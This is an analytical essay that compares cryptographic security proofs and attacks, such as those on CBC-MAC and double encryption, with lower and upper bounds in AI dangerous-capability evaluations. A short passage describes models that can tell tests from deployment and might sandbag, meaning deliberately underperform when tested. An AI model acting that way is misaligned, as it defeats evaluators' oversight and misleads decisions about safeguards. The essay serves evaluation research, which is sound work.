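# Certifying that an AI model has a dangerous capability: lower bounds from explicit elicitation, and whether an upper bound can match them

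## Adversary bounds in cryptography and capability tests in AI

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help people cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding an amateur through producing a pathogen. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release, and use the results to decide who may access the model and what safeguards it needs.

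*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests models for dangerous capabilities. The developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which access to the model would make an attacker significantly more dangerous than existing tools already do. It would be unethical to test whether an amateur with a chatbot can really build a weapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks. These range from multiple-choice questions on synthesising a pathogen to trials in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help. If the scores stay below the threshold, the developer can make an inability argument that the model cannot do the harmful thing and therefore needs no special safeguards.

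Cryptographers have long had to defend claims of this kind. When they call an encryption scheme secure, they claim that nobody with certain resources can break it, even using ideas the designer never had. In exact security, also known as concrete security, they state such claims as explicit formulas and prove an upper bound on what any attacker with given resources can achieve. They then look for an actual attack that comes close to that bound. Evaluators of AI models have many successful elicitations, which are analogous to attacks, but it is much less clear that they have anything like the upper bound.

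### What a test result depends on

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. It did not conclude the same about well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

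The same model failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial plant. AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about the model's skill against industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

A footnote in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how much a failure can depend on the test's settings. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, the same model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

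Evaluators call the work of getting a model to perform *elicitation*. The techniques listed in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split up a task;
- tools such as a command line or internet access;
- generating many answers and keeping the best;
- a scaffold, meaning a program around the model that guides it through repeated steps;
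- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work.

Shah and colleagues also count fine-tuning, which is further training of the model, as elicitation. An elicitation strategy is any explicit procedure of this sort, and its elicitation budget is the stated limits on attempts, tokens, computing power and human hours. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

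*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older but still strong example. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a better scaffold built by another team, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several. The 5% figure was accurate for one way of using the model but greatly understated what the model could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of academic evaluations, makes the general point that a statement about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

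### "Some strategy" and "every strategy"

The difference between success and failure is a matter of logic before it is a matter of statistics. Fix a model, a kind of task and a budget, and pick a success rate θ that would be worrying. The two opposing claims are then:

- Capable: *some* strategy within the budget succeeds at a rate of at least θ.
- Incapable: *every* strategy within the budget succeeds at a rate below θ.

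One example is enough to show that a model has a capability within a given budget. To show that the model lacks it, an evaluator must rule out every prompt, scaffold and training run that the budget allows, including those nobody has thought of. Each failed strategy rules out only one candidate, and even the prompts of a given length, though finite in number, are far too many to try.

Barnett and Thiergart write that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the capability. This is true only if the judge (the rule, program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded) decided correctly. To show that the model contributed something, the result must also beat the baseline, which is what the same budget achieves without the model. Three successes in ten attempts prove that the success rate is above zero, but the true rate may not be 30%. Barnett and Thiergart also caution that a capability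 shown on a test may not carry over to a different setting.

Kaur (2026) quantifies the asymmetry in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a testing procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies by 1/ε the odds that the model is capable under some elicitation procedure. When ε is 1%, that is a factor of 100. If the harmful output is rare, a null result, in which every attempt failed, leaves those odds roughly unchanged.

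Null results still have value, as Kaur argues. They can be strong evidence on the narrower question of how often a particular procedure, with its prompts and scoring rule, produces a harmful output. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 520 independent prompts would produce no harmful outputs only about once in 186 tries, so a clean run of that length is good reason to think the rate is lower. But the rate depends on both the model and the procedure, so the clean run puts no limit on how often a different procedure would produce harmful outputs.

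People who study evaluations generally accept these points. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below, and proves a version of the claim. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that, as a result, an outsider with more compute, better software around the model or different hunches can exceed the number that an AI company published. There is most to gain from better reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 conference participants contributed, recommends that evaluators document the elicitation procedure and the success criteria along with the result.

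### Adversaries, oracles and advantage

In cryptography, an *adversary* is any algorithm that tries to defeat a scheme. A security claim covers all adversaries up to some limit on their resources.

The adversary usually works through an *oracle*, a black box that takes an input and returns an output without revealing how it was computed. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share a secret key, so an outsider cannot encrypt anything. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) therefore gives the adversary an encryption oracle to model an attacker who can see chosen messages in encrypted form.

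One of their tests is a guessing game. The adversary sends the oracle pairs of messages of equal length. The oracle either encrypts the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair, and the adversary has to work out which. It outputs 1 for "right" and 0 for "left". Its *advantage* is

Pr[it outputs 1 when the oracle encrypts the right message] − Pr[it outputs 1 when the oracle encrypts the left message].

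An adversary that tosses a coin has an advantage of ½ − ½ = 0, and one that is always correct has an advantage of 1. Advantage therefore measures how much better an adversary does than guessing.

An adversary can easily win this game against electronic codebook mode (ECB), an old way of encrypting long messages. A block cipher such as DES scrambles short blocks of data under a secret key, and ECB applies the cipher to each block of the message separately, so identical blocks come out identical. The adversary sends one pair in which the left message is a block repeated twice and the right message is two different blocks. If the two halves of the reply match, the oracle is encrypting the left message; otherwise it is encrypting the right one. This attack takes one query and almost no computing, and its advantage is 1. A thousand failed attempts to guess the key would not have revealed this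 weakness. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) uses ECB to show that a scheme can be insecure even when the cipher inside it is good.

The adversary's resources are its running time, the number of its queries and the amount of data it sees in reply. Bellare and colleagues count these separately because a real attacker usually finds it harder to obtain genuine encrypted messages than to run a computer for longer. They define the scheme's *advantage function* as the largest advantage that any adversary can achieve with given resources. An explicit attack gives a lower bound on this maximum, and a proof gives an upper bound. In Bellare's account, the security of the scheme is completely known when the two bounds meet. They very nearly meet for CBC-MAC, a widely used method of authenticating messages.

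### How the two fields line up

| Cryptography | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Scheme | Model |
| Attack | Elicitation strategy |
| Limits on queries and running time | Elicitation budget |
| Success by guessing | Baseline |
| Rule for winning the game | Judge |
| Maximum break probability (advantage function) | Capability function: the highest success rate that any strategy within the budget can get from the model |

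A successful elicitation refutes a claim that a model is incapable, just as a successful attack refutes a claim that a cryptographic scheme is secure. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous is therefore in the position of the scheme's designer, and the evaluator who elicits the capability is in the position of the codebreaker. These roles are easy to mix up because "capable" sounds like praise and "broken" does not.

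The table also omits some differences. An evaluator inside an AI company can often train the model further as well as query it, because they have access to its weights (the numbers set by training). This only adds to the strategies available to the evaluator. A more serious difference is that the encryption oracle in the guessing game follows the same rule whoever queries it, while a model may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites models that can distinguish between testing and deployment as part of the growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities. A model with that ability could sandbag, meaning that it performs worse because it is being tested.

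Cryptographers prove upper bounds on what an adversary can do by making an assumption about some component, typically that a block cipher's output looks random to anyone without the key. AI capability tests have no comparable upper bound, because language models aren't designed from components with known limits.

### Two meanings of "elicitation"

AISI uses "elicitation" to mean a search for what a model can do, which gives a lower bound on its capability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a Redwood Research post by Clymer, instead defines elicitation as "a procedure that upper bounds the performance a model might achieve" on a task in a deployment. A reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake a lower bound for an upper bound.

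The techniques are much the same in both. Clymer adds the step of replacing the people who might misuse the model with a "bounding adversary" at least as dangerous as they are. The developer then takes this adversary's best result as a limit on theirs. A red team of 100 contractors paid to attack the system full-time might stand in for lone terrorists, who are fewer and probably less skilled. If the model itself may be holding back, the developer also needs a substitute for the model that behaves at least as badly as the real one might in deployment.

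The resulting number is an upper bound only if the substitute really is the stronger party. It is also narrower than the claim of incapability above, because it covers every strategy that these particular people would find rather than every strategy within the budget. That may be enough for some decisions. Barnett and Thiergart accept the idea in principle for human misuse, but judge that current evaluations do not meet the condition. Clymer doubts that any red team could stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", which is roughly what it would have to do once a company publishes a model's weights. Shah and colleagues face the same difficulty. They aim for as much elicitation effort as a motivated bad actor would make, but concede that there is no clear point at which to stop, since some further improvement is always possible.

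From here on, elicitation means the search, and an upper bound is a separate claim that needs its own argument. The first remaining question is what level of capability an explicit strategy with a stated budget certifies when it succeeds often enough, and with what confidence. The second is whether anything can supply an upper bound close enough to that level to play the role of a security proof in cryptography.

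## How a security proof is paired with a matching attack

CBC-MAC uses a block cipher to detect tampering. The sender computes a short tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), from the message and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key, recomputes the tag, and rejects the message if the two tags differ. CBC-MAC was a US and international standard, and banks used it heavily, before anyone had proved it safe. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (2000), in *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*, gave the first proof, which they had published in preliminary form in 1994. Until then, they write, it seemed entirely possible that the scheme was insecure even with a good cipher inside it, as ECB is. Their paper pairs the proof with an analysis of an attack.

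### The scheme and the forgery game

A block cipher encrypts blocks of l bits. Under a fixed key it never turns two different blocks into the same one, so it is a permutation of the set of l-bit blocks. DES has l = 64, and its successor AES has l = 128.

Write F for the cipher under the secret key, and ⊕ for the operation that compares two blocks bit by bit and outputs 1 wherever they differ. To tag a message of m blocks x₁, x₂, …, xₘ, CBC-MAC starts from an all-zero block y₀ and computes

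yᵢ = F(yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ) for i = 1, 2, …, m.

The last value, yₘ, is the tag.

The adversary is a *forger*. The game begins with a randomly chosen key, which the forger does not see. The forger can ask an oracle for the tags of messages it chooses, and can pick each message after seeing the earlier tags. It then outputs one message and one tag. It wins if the tag is correct for that message and it never asked the oracle for that message's tag. The message can be gibberish, since any forgery counts as a break.

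Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway call a scheme's advantage function its *insecurity function*. For a MAC, it is the highest success probability of any forger that makes at most q queries and runs for at most time t. The definition subtracts no baseline, because a blind guess at an l-bit tag has only a 1 in 2^l chance of succeeding.

Theorists usually made asymptotic claims instead, showing that the success of any reasonably fast adversary becomes negligible as the key gets longer. Such a claim doesn't help with DES, whose key and block lengths are fixed. Theorists also paid little attention to exact formulas, so their proofs were often too wasteful to use in practice. In exact security, every scheme has an insecurity function. No formal line separates secure from insecure, so users decide whether the function's value is low enough for an adversary with the resources they are worried about.

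The proof covers only messages of exactly m blocks. If lengths can vary, a forger can break CBC-MAC with certainty using two queries. It first asks for the tag of a single block b and receives c = F(b), then asks for the tag of the single block c and receives d = F(c). The two-block message made of b followed by a block of zeros has the tag F(F(b) ⊕ 0) = F(c) = d, so the forger knows this tag without having asked for it. Putting the message's length in the first block repairs the scheme, but adding it as a final block doesn't.

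### The upper bound

Write forge(q, t) for the insecurity function of CBC-MAC. Write cipher(q, t) for the cipher's own insecurity, meaning the largest advantage that any program can have in telling the cipher under a random key from a random permutation. Theorem 4.1 of the paper then states that

forge(q, t) ≤ cipher(mq, t′) + (2q²m² + 1) / 2^l,

provided that mq is at most 2^((l+1)/2). The time t′ is t plus a small allowance for the work of computing tags.

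The proof turns any successful forger into a program that attacks the cipher. This program has an oracle that is either the cipher or a random permutation. It runs the forger, uses the oracle to compute the tags the forger requests, and checks the final forgery. If the forgery is valid, the program guesses that the oracle is the cipher. This guess is reliable only if the forger would rarely succeed against a random permutation, so the proof also needs a bound on its success there, which has three parts.

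The easiest case is an ideal MAC that gives every message an independent random l-bit tag. The forger can only guess the tag of a new message, and it succeeds with probability 1/2^l.

CBC-MAC falls short of this ideal even when F is a random function, because two intermediate values can coincide (a collision). Until that happens, every tag is a fresh random block and the forger learns nothing from it. With n values already computed, the next one causes a collision with probability at most 3n/2^l. Summing over the mq values in the whole game gives a total probability of at most 1.5q²m²/2^l. This limit holds however much computing the forger does, since it depends on the number of queries.

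Finally, F is a permutation, so it never repeats an output, while a random function sometimes does. Over mq calls, this difference can change the forger's success by at most 0.5q²m²/2^l. The three amounts add up to (2q²m² + 1)/2^l.

This part of the bound comes from the chaining, so a better cipher with the same block length would not reduce it. Suppose someone uses AES to tag q = 2^30 messages, about a billion, each of m = 2^10 blocks or 16 kilobytes. Then

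(2 × 2^60 × 2^20 + 1) / 2^128 ≈ 2^-47 ≈ 7.1 × 10^-15.

The chance of a forgery is at most this number plus the attacker's advantage in telling AES from a random permutation. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway also read the result in reverse, as a way to turn a forgery into an attack on the underlying cipher. If someone found a practical way to forge a tag with probability 1% after seeing a billion such messages, the proof would show how to convert it into an equally practical way to tell AES from a random permutation, with an advantage of almost exactly 1%.

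### The birthday attack

The attack uses an idea that Preneel and van Oorschot, and independently Krawczyk, had found earlier. It needs messages of at least two blocks and works as follows.

1. The forger picks different first blocks a₁, a₂, … and random second blocks r₁, r₂, …, one pair for each message. It fills the remaining m − 2 blocks of every message with zeros and asks for all the tags.
2. It looks for two messages, i and j, with the same tag. If there are none, it gives up.
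3. If there is a match, the forger can conclude something about the inside of the computation. The two messages are identical after the second block, and F is a permutation, so equal tags are possible only if F(aᵢ) ⊕ rᵢ = F(aⱼ) ⊕ rⱼ.
4. The forger picks any non-zero block d and changes the second blocks to rᵢ ⊕ d and rⱼ ⊕ d. This changes both sides of the equation in the same way, so the two altered messages also share a tag.
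5. It asks for the tag of altered message i and submits it as the tag of altered message j, which it never asked about.

The forger wins whenever there is a match in step 2. Because the second blocks are random, the values F(aᵢ) ⊕ rᵢ are independent random blocks, and the question is how likely it is that two of them coincide. This is the birthday problem, named after the fact that in a group of only 23 people two probably share a birthday. With q messages there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance of at least one match is at least

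1 − e^(−q(q−1)/2^(l+1)).

For q up to 2^((l+1)/2), this is at least 0.316q(q − 1)/2^l, where 0.316 is half of 1 − 1/e. Step 5 takes one more query. A forger with q queries in all can therefore tag q − 1 messages in step 1, and it succeeds with probability at least

0.316(q − 1)(q − 2) / 2^l.

Most of the forger's work is sorting the tags to find a match. With AES and q = 2^30, the forger succeeds with probability at least about 1.1 × 10^-21. That probability is too small to measure by running the attack, but the bound can be calculated from the forger's random choices alone. The bound holds for every key and every permutation F, including a perfect one.

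### The gap between them

For messages of m blocks, the upper bound is about 6.3m² times the attack's success probability, or 6.6 million times for messages of 1,024 blocks. Both formulas grow with the square of the number of queries, so no better proof could remove that growth. The upper bound also grows with the square of the message length, but the attack's success probability does not increase with length.

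This matters to anyone deciding when to change keys. With AES and 1,024-block messages, the upper bound reaches 1 at about 2^53.5 messages and no longer guarantees anything. The birthday attack needs about 2^64.3 messages for an even chance of success. Between those figures, neither the proof nor the attack establishes whether CBC-MAC is safe. With DES, which has 64-bit blocks, the upper bound reaches 1 after about 3 million messages.

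Bellare, Pietrzak and Rogaway (2005), in *Improved Security Analyses for CBC MACs*, reduced the dependence on length from m² to roughly m. For a random permutation, they bounded the advantage in telling CBC-MAC from a random function by

(mq² / 2^l) × (12 + 8m³ / 2^l).

The result holds if no message is the beginning of another, which is always true of messages of equal length. Much of the improvement came from treating F as a permutation throughout. The earlier proof used random functions as an intermediate step, and in the AES example that step alone adds a term about forty times the new bound.

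The new proof had a mistake. Bellare, Pietrzak and Rogaway counted the ways in which intermediate values can coincide by drawing each computation as a graph, where a coincidence appears as two paths meeting. Jha and Nandi found in *Revisiting Structure Graphs* (2016) that a key lemma overlooked some of these graphs. The error invalidated the 2005 proofs and a 2006 proof that relied on the same lemma. Jha and Nandi then proved a replacement bound of about σq/2^l, where σ is the total number of blocks in all the queries. For messages of equal length, σ is mq, so the bound is again about mq²/2^l.

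These are the values for AES with q = 2^30 and m = 2^10, leaving out the cipher's own insecurity:

| Result | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, 2000 | (2q²m² + 1) / 2^l | 7.1 × 10^-15 |
| Upper bound, 2005 (flawed proof) | (mq² / 2^l) × (12 + 8m³ / 2^l) | 4.2 × 10^-17 |
| Upper bound, 2016 | about mq² / 2^l | about 3.5 × 10^-18 |
| Birthday attack | 0.316(q − 1)(q − 2) / 2^l | 1.1 × 10^-21 |

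*On The Exact Security of Message Authentication Using Pseudorandom Functions* (Jha, Mandal and Nandi, 2017) compared the known attacks and bounds, and equal-length CBC-MAC still had a gap of the order of the message length, m. The closely related EMAC, which encrypts the CBC-MAC tag again under a second key, had no such gap. For messages that are not extremely long, its upper bound and the birthday attack are both of order q²/2^l. Jha, Mandal and Nandi also found a stronger attack, with an advantage of order mq²/2^l, on CBC-MAC built from a random function. The extra factor of m is therefore real for random functions, but for permutations it may only reflect the limits of current proofs.

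The flawed lemma stood for more than ten years, and other proofs in this literature could not be found. Balachandran, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Randomness Extraction and Key Derivation Using the CBC and Cascade Modes*, looked for the proofs of three results on CBC from 2004. The original paper had referred readers to a full version, which they could not obtain despite several attempts, so they supplied the proofs themselves. In both cases the old bounds turned out to be about right, but people had relied on them without a valid public proof. An attack is easier to check, because anyone can run the birthday attack on a toy cipher with small blocks and see whether the forged tags are accepted.

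### Double encryption, where the bounds meet

*Security Amplification by Composition* (Aiello, Bellare and colleagues, 1998) studies encrypting a block twice, under two independent keys. A DES key has only 56 bits, so an attacker with enough computers can try every key. Double encryption with DES uses 112 bits of key, and the question is how much security the extra bits add.

They worked with an *ideal cipher*, in which each key selects its own completely random permutation. The adversary has one oracle that is either the double cipher under two secret random keys or an unrelated random permutation, and it must tell which. It can also run the ordinary cipher forwards or backwards under any key it likes. Let κ be the number of bits in one key and t the number of these ordinary cipher computations. Then no adversary has an advantage greater than

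t² / 2^(2κ).

With t computations, an adversary can try at most t keys, and so at most t² of the 2^(2κ) possible pairs of keys. Until it tries both of the right keys, every pair it hasn't eliminated remains equally likely, and the replies it sees have the same distribution whichever oracle it has.

The matching attack is a version of *meet in the middle*. An attacker who knows a block and its double encryption can encrypt the first forwards under candidates for the first key, and decrypt the second backwards under candidates for the second key. The right pair of keys gives the same value in the middle. The textbook attack goes through all the keys. The version that Aiello and colleagues analysed tries only as many as its budget allows:

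1. The adversary asks its first oracle to encrypt s known blocks.
2. It picks t/2s candidates for the first key and t/2s for the second. It encrypts the s original blocks forwards under each of the former and decrypts the s replies backwards under each of the latter, which takes t computations in total.
3. It bets on the double cipher if some forward result agrees with some backward result on all s blocks.

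Both of the true keys are among the candidates with probability (t/2s)²/2^(2κ). False matches can also occur, so the adversary chooses s large enough for them to cost at most half of this probability. The resulting advantage is at least

(1 / 8s²) × t² / 2^(2κ).

For DES, s = 2 is enough, so the attack comes within a factor of 32 of the upper bound for every budget of at least four computations that is too small to try every key. With t = 2^45, for example, no adversary has an advantage above 2^-22, and this attack achieves at least 2^-27. Unlike the gap for CBC-MAC, the factor of 32 doesn't grow with the adversary's resources or the amount of data.

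How much double encryption improves security depends on the attacker's budget, t. Aiello and colleagues write that security is "not a number, but a function of the resources invested". The greatest possible advantage against single encryption is about t/2^κ, and double encryption squares it, so at t = 2^45 the advantage falls from 2^-11 to 2^-22. But both expressions reach 1 at t = 2^κ, so an attacker who can try every key gains about as much against two encryptions as against one. Double encryption would therefore seem useless if security were measured only by the budget at which a scheme fails.

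### What the pairing depends on

In both examples, the attack targets a fixed family of functions with a random secret key. Every probability is an average over the choice of key and the adversary's own random choices. Once the key is set, the same query always gets the same reply. Bellare, Pietrzak and Rogaway explicitly assume that their oracles are deterministic and stateless. Both the proofs and the attacks depend on this assumption. In step 3 of the birthday attack, the forger infers from two equal tags that two hidden values are equal, and uses this in a later query. The forger could not rely on that inference if the tagging function had changed in the meantime or had responded to the pattern of earlier queries.

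The pairing also needs an exact definition of resources. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway define an adversary as a program for a particular kind of computer, the random access machine. They count the program's length as part of its running time, since otherwise a forger could include an enormous table of precomputed answers without it counting toward the limit. The maximum still covers short programs that exist but that nobody knows how to write. An adversary can also use unlimited amounts of any resource the definition omits. The double-encryption result, for instance, doesn't limit memory. With t = 2^50 against double DES, the adversary would have to store about 280 trillion intermediate results and match them against as many others, which in practice would be a serious obstacle.

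Cryptographers can derive the attack's probability of success mathematically from its construction, with no sampling error, even at budgets where nobody could run the attack. This probability and the upper bound are both formulas, so cryptographers can compare them across the whole range of q or t.

The first term in the upper bound for CBC-MAC, cipher(mq, t′), is the insecurity of AES or DES, and nobody has proved a useful limit on it. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway say that users have to estimate it from what is known about attacks on the cipher, and that the estimates are "of necessity" conjectural. So the figure of 7.1 × 10^-15 limits the risk from the chaining, but it limits the total risk only if AES is as strong as people believe.

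The double-encryption bound has no such term because Aiello and colleagues build the assumption into their model, which treats the cipher as ideal. DES is not an ideal cipher, and their theorem does not cover attacks that exploit its internal structure. They say that they have not proved double DES secure.

Checking the proof by computer doesn't remove the conjecture either. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (Ye, Green and colleagues, 2017) gives a machine-checked security proof for a widely used random number generator and links it to a proof that the C program does what the specification requires. Machine checking would have caught an error like the one Jha and Nandi found, but the security proof still assumes that part of SHA-2, a standard hash function, behaves like a random function to anyone without the key. "No one knows how to prove these," Ye and colleagues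 write of such assumptions, though they add that making them is uncontroversial.

Cryptographers believe the conjectures largely because good attackers have tried to refute them for a long time and failed. That is a null result, the same kind of evidence that a failed elicitation provides about an AI model. As Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway point out, a security proof lets attackers concentrate on the cipher, and confidence in the cipher then carries over to CBC-MAC with a known loss. Otherwise, every scheme built on AES would need its own history of failed attacks. The proof also had to assume the right property of the cipher. Resistance to forgery would not have been enough, because An and Bellare constructed a function that resists forgery but whose CBC version does not.

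An algorithm can have a weakness that a long record of failed attacks has not revealed. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so the announcement is not evidence against AES specifically. A similar discovery about AES would leave Theorem 4.1 true but increase its first term, perhaps so much that the bound no longer ruled out forgery.

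## Defining capability as a function of an elicitation budget

Defining the AI counterpart of a scheme's advantage function takes four ingredients:

- M, a model with given weights;
- D, a distribution of task instances, such as a program that generates random puzzles;
- J, a judge that accepts or rejects each submitted answer;
- B, an elicitation budget, which can include training.

A strategy S takes a task instance, does whatever the budget allows with M, and submits an answer. Its success rate is

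rate(S, M) = Pr[J accepts the answer that S submits for an instance drawn from D].

The probability covers the choice of instance and any randomness in the strategy, the model or the judge. The capability function is then

cap(M, B) = sup of rate(S, M) over all strategies S within B.

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no strategy's success rate exceeds. If there is a best strategy, the supremum is its success rate.

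Any strategy within the budget gives a lower bound, since its success rate cannot exceed the supremum. The function also never falls as the budget grows. Suppose every limit in B′ is at least as high as the same limit in B. Then B′ allows every strategy that B allows, because a strategy doesn't have to use up its budget, and a supremum over a larger set cannot be smaller. For any S within B,

rate(S, M) ≤ cap(M, B) ≤ cap(M, B′).

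A lower bound shown with one elicitation budget also holds for any budget that has at least as much of every resource. It may not hold for a budget with more tokens but fewer human hours.

A particular strategy can get worse with more resources. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, trained a coding model on its own successful solutions to hacking exercises. Five passes through this data improved its results on new exercises. Ten passes made its solutions more alike, which lowered its score when it had many attempts at each exercise. The capability function does not fall, because the larger budget still allows people to stop after five passes. Mahran models one configured system at a time, so he has to assume that extra elicitation never removes a distinction the system could already draw, though he notes that a change of prompt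 can remove one.

### An example with a prompt, a tool and a helper

In this example, a program writes pages of clues, and the clues on each page determine a four-digit code. The judge allows one submission per page and accepts only the right code. An evaluator tries three strategies on a model M, then repeats them with a weaker model and with no model. The percentages are invented and represent true success rates, not estimates from a sample.

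| Strategy | Budget | With M | With a weaker model | With no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | B₁: one reply | 20% | 5% | 0.01% (a random guess) |
| Prompt and tool | B₂: as B₁, plus ten minutes of running code | 55% | 15% | 10% (a script written beforehand) |
| Prompt, tool and helper | B₃: as B₂, plus an hour of a person's time | 90% | 88% | 87% (the person with the tool) |

Each budget contains the one above it. The column for M shows that cap(M, B₁) is at least 20%, cap(M, B₂) at least 55% and cap(M, B₃) at least 90%. The capability function does not separate M's contribution from the helper's, so the last bound correctly describes what people can achieve with M and an hour of help, even though the helper would have done nearly as well alone.

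### Definitions without a supremum over strategies

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) also defines capability mathematically, but it generalises over tasks instead of strategies. A task is a distribution over test items together with a judge. A capability is any quantity that depends only on how the judge's verdicts are distributed when the model attempts each task in a chosen family. It could be the average error on each task, or the worst average error in the family. The evaluator cannot retrain or modify the model. The paper treats capability as an intrinsic property of the model with respect to the intended tasks, and its definition does not include the evaluation strategy.

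Their definition applies to a model combined with one particular strategy, so M with a prompt is one system and M with a prompt and a tool is another. In the example, these systems have success rates of 20% and 55%, and the definition doesn't specify which rate is the capability of M. *Frontier Lag* cites results from the evaluation organisation METR in which, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

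A developer who wants to know what users could do with a model needs the supremum, but it is harder to estimate than Wu and colleagues' quantity. In some settings, an evaluator can estimate their quantity with a manageable number of test items. (For rule-like tasks, they prove that no feasible number is enough, a result that bears on upper bounds.) No amount of sampling from D can estimate the capability function, because the sample contains only strategies that somebody tried.

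We can also fix the success rate and ask for the smallest budget that reaches it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) do this in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to the model's weights. This is the inverse of the capability function, with program length as the only budget. No algorithm can compute the shortest length in general, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound on it, just as any working strategy gives a lower bound on capability. Using programs as small as 151 kilobytes, they adapted language models to perform strongly on some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions.

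Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the final program but not the effort of finding it. This is reasonable for measuring how much information a model already contains about a task, but it can make the answer meaningless for dangerous capabilities.

### Answers hidden in the strategy

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a fingerprint of n bits. Two different messages with the same fingerprint are a *collision*, and a good hash function makes collisions infeasible to find. But collisions must exist, since there are 2^(n+1) − 1 messages of at most n bits and only 2^n fingerprints. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that there must then be a short program that contains a collision and prints it. For n = 256, the two messages fit in 64 bytes. The best success rate of any efficient program is therefore 1 for every hash function,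 good or bad, even if nobody can write the program. A hash function is collision-resistant, in Rogaway's words, because of "humanity's inability to find a collision, not the computational complexity of printing one".

The capability function has the same problem. Suppose a test has a single fixed task, such as exploiting a particular flaw in a particular program. If the flaw is exploitable, some piece of text is a working exploit. Any budget that allows a long enough prompt also allows the strategy of giving the model this text and telling it to repeat it. So cap(M, B) is close to 1 for every model that can copy text, including one with no knowledge of hacking. This is true even if nobody has discovered the exploit yet.

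Rogaway's solution is to state theorems about explicit procedures. The cryptographer writes down a procedure that turns any successful attack on a protocol into a collision-finding program, instead of proving only that such a program exists if the attack does. Anyone who knows how to break the protocol then also knows how to find collisions. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, object that Rogaway never defines "explicitly given". They doubt that any definition could allow ordinary security proofs and still exclude a procedure that ignores the attack and prints a collision.

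An evaluator who claims a lower bound can avoid this dispute by taking "explicit" to mean that they wrote the strategy down and ran it. A proof that a working prompt exists doesn't count. But this requirement is not enough, because evaluators often know the answers to their own tests, and an answer can end up in a prompt, a tool or a set of training examples.

One remedy is to draw the task instances after fixing the strategy. Cryptographers do the equivalent with *keyed* hash functions, where a random public key selects one function from a large family. The adversary must fix its program before the key is drawn, so a collision stored for one key is very unlikely to work for another. In the puzzle example, suppose the generator can produce a million pages, all equally likely. A prompt that stores the codes for 50 of them would score 100% on a fixed test made of those pages. On freshly drawn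 pages, the stored codes can add at most 50 in a million, or 0.005 percentage points. In general, if no instance has a probability above p, k stored answers can raise the success rate by at most kp.

Rogaway is dissatisfied with keys because real hash functions don't have them. NIST, the US standards agency, published a single function, SHA-1, and never claimed to have drawn it at random from a family. Cryptanalysts try to find a collision in that function. Dangerous capabilities can be equally specific. If the worry is that a model could help someone make one particular pathogen, success on randomly drawn tasks of a similar kind is only indirect evidence.

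Testing on fresh instances also doesn't remove general methods from a prompt. Suppose a specialist spends 40 hours writing a guide to solving the clue pages, and M's success rate with the guide and the tool rises from 55% to 85%. The guide contains no answers and works on pages nobody has seen before. Whether 85% is a fair lower bound for M on the budget B₂ depends on whether the 40 hours count toward B₂.

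### The cost of finding a strategy

Bernstein and Lange show how much difference this can make in cryptography. Their clearest example is P-256, a standard elliptic curve used in digital signatures and key exchange. The best ordinary attack recovers a private key in about 2^128 steps by taking pseudorandom walks through points on the curve until two of them meet. An attacker with a table of the end points of about 2^85 earlier walks needs only about 2^86 steps, because a new walk is quite likely to run into one of the old ones. Computing the table takes about 2^170 steps, far more than the ordinary attack. But the standard definition leaves out that computation because it counts only running time and program length, and by that measure P-256 can be broken at about 2^86.

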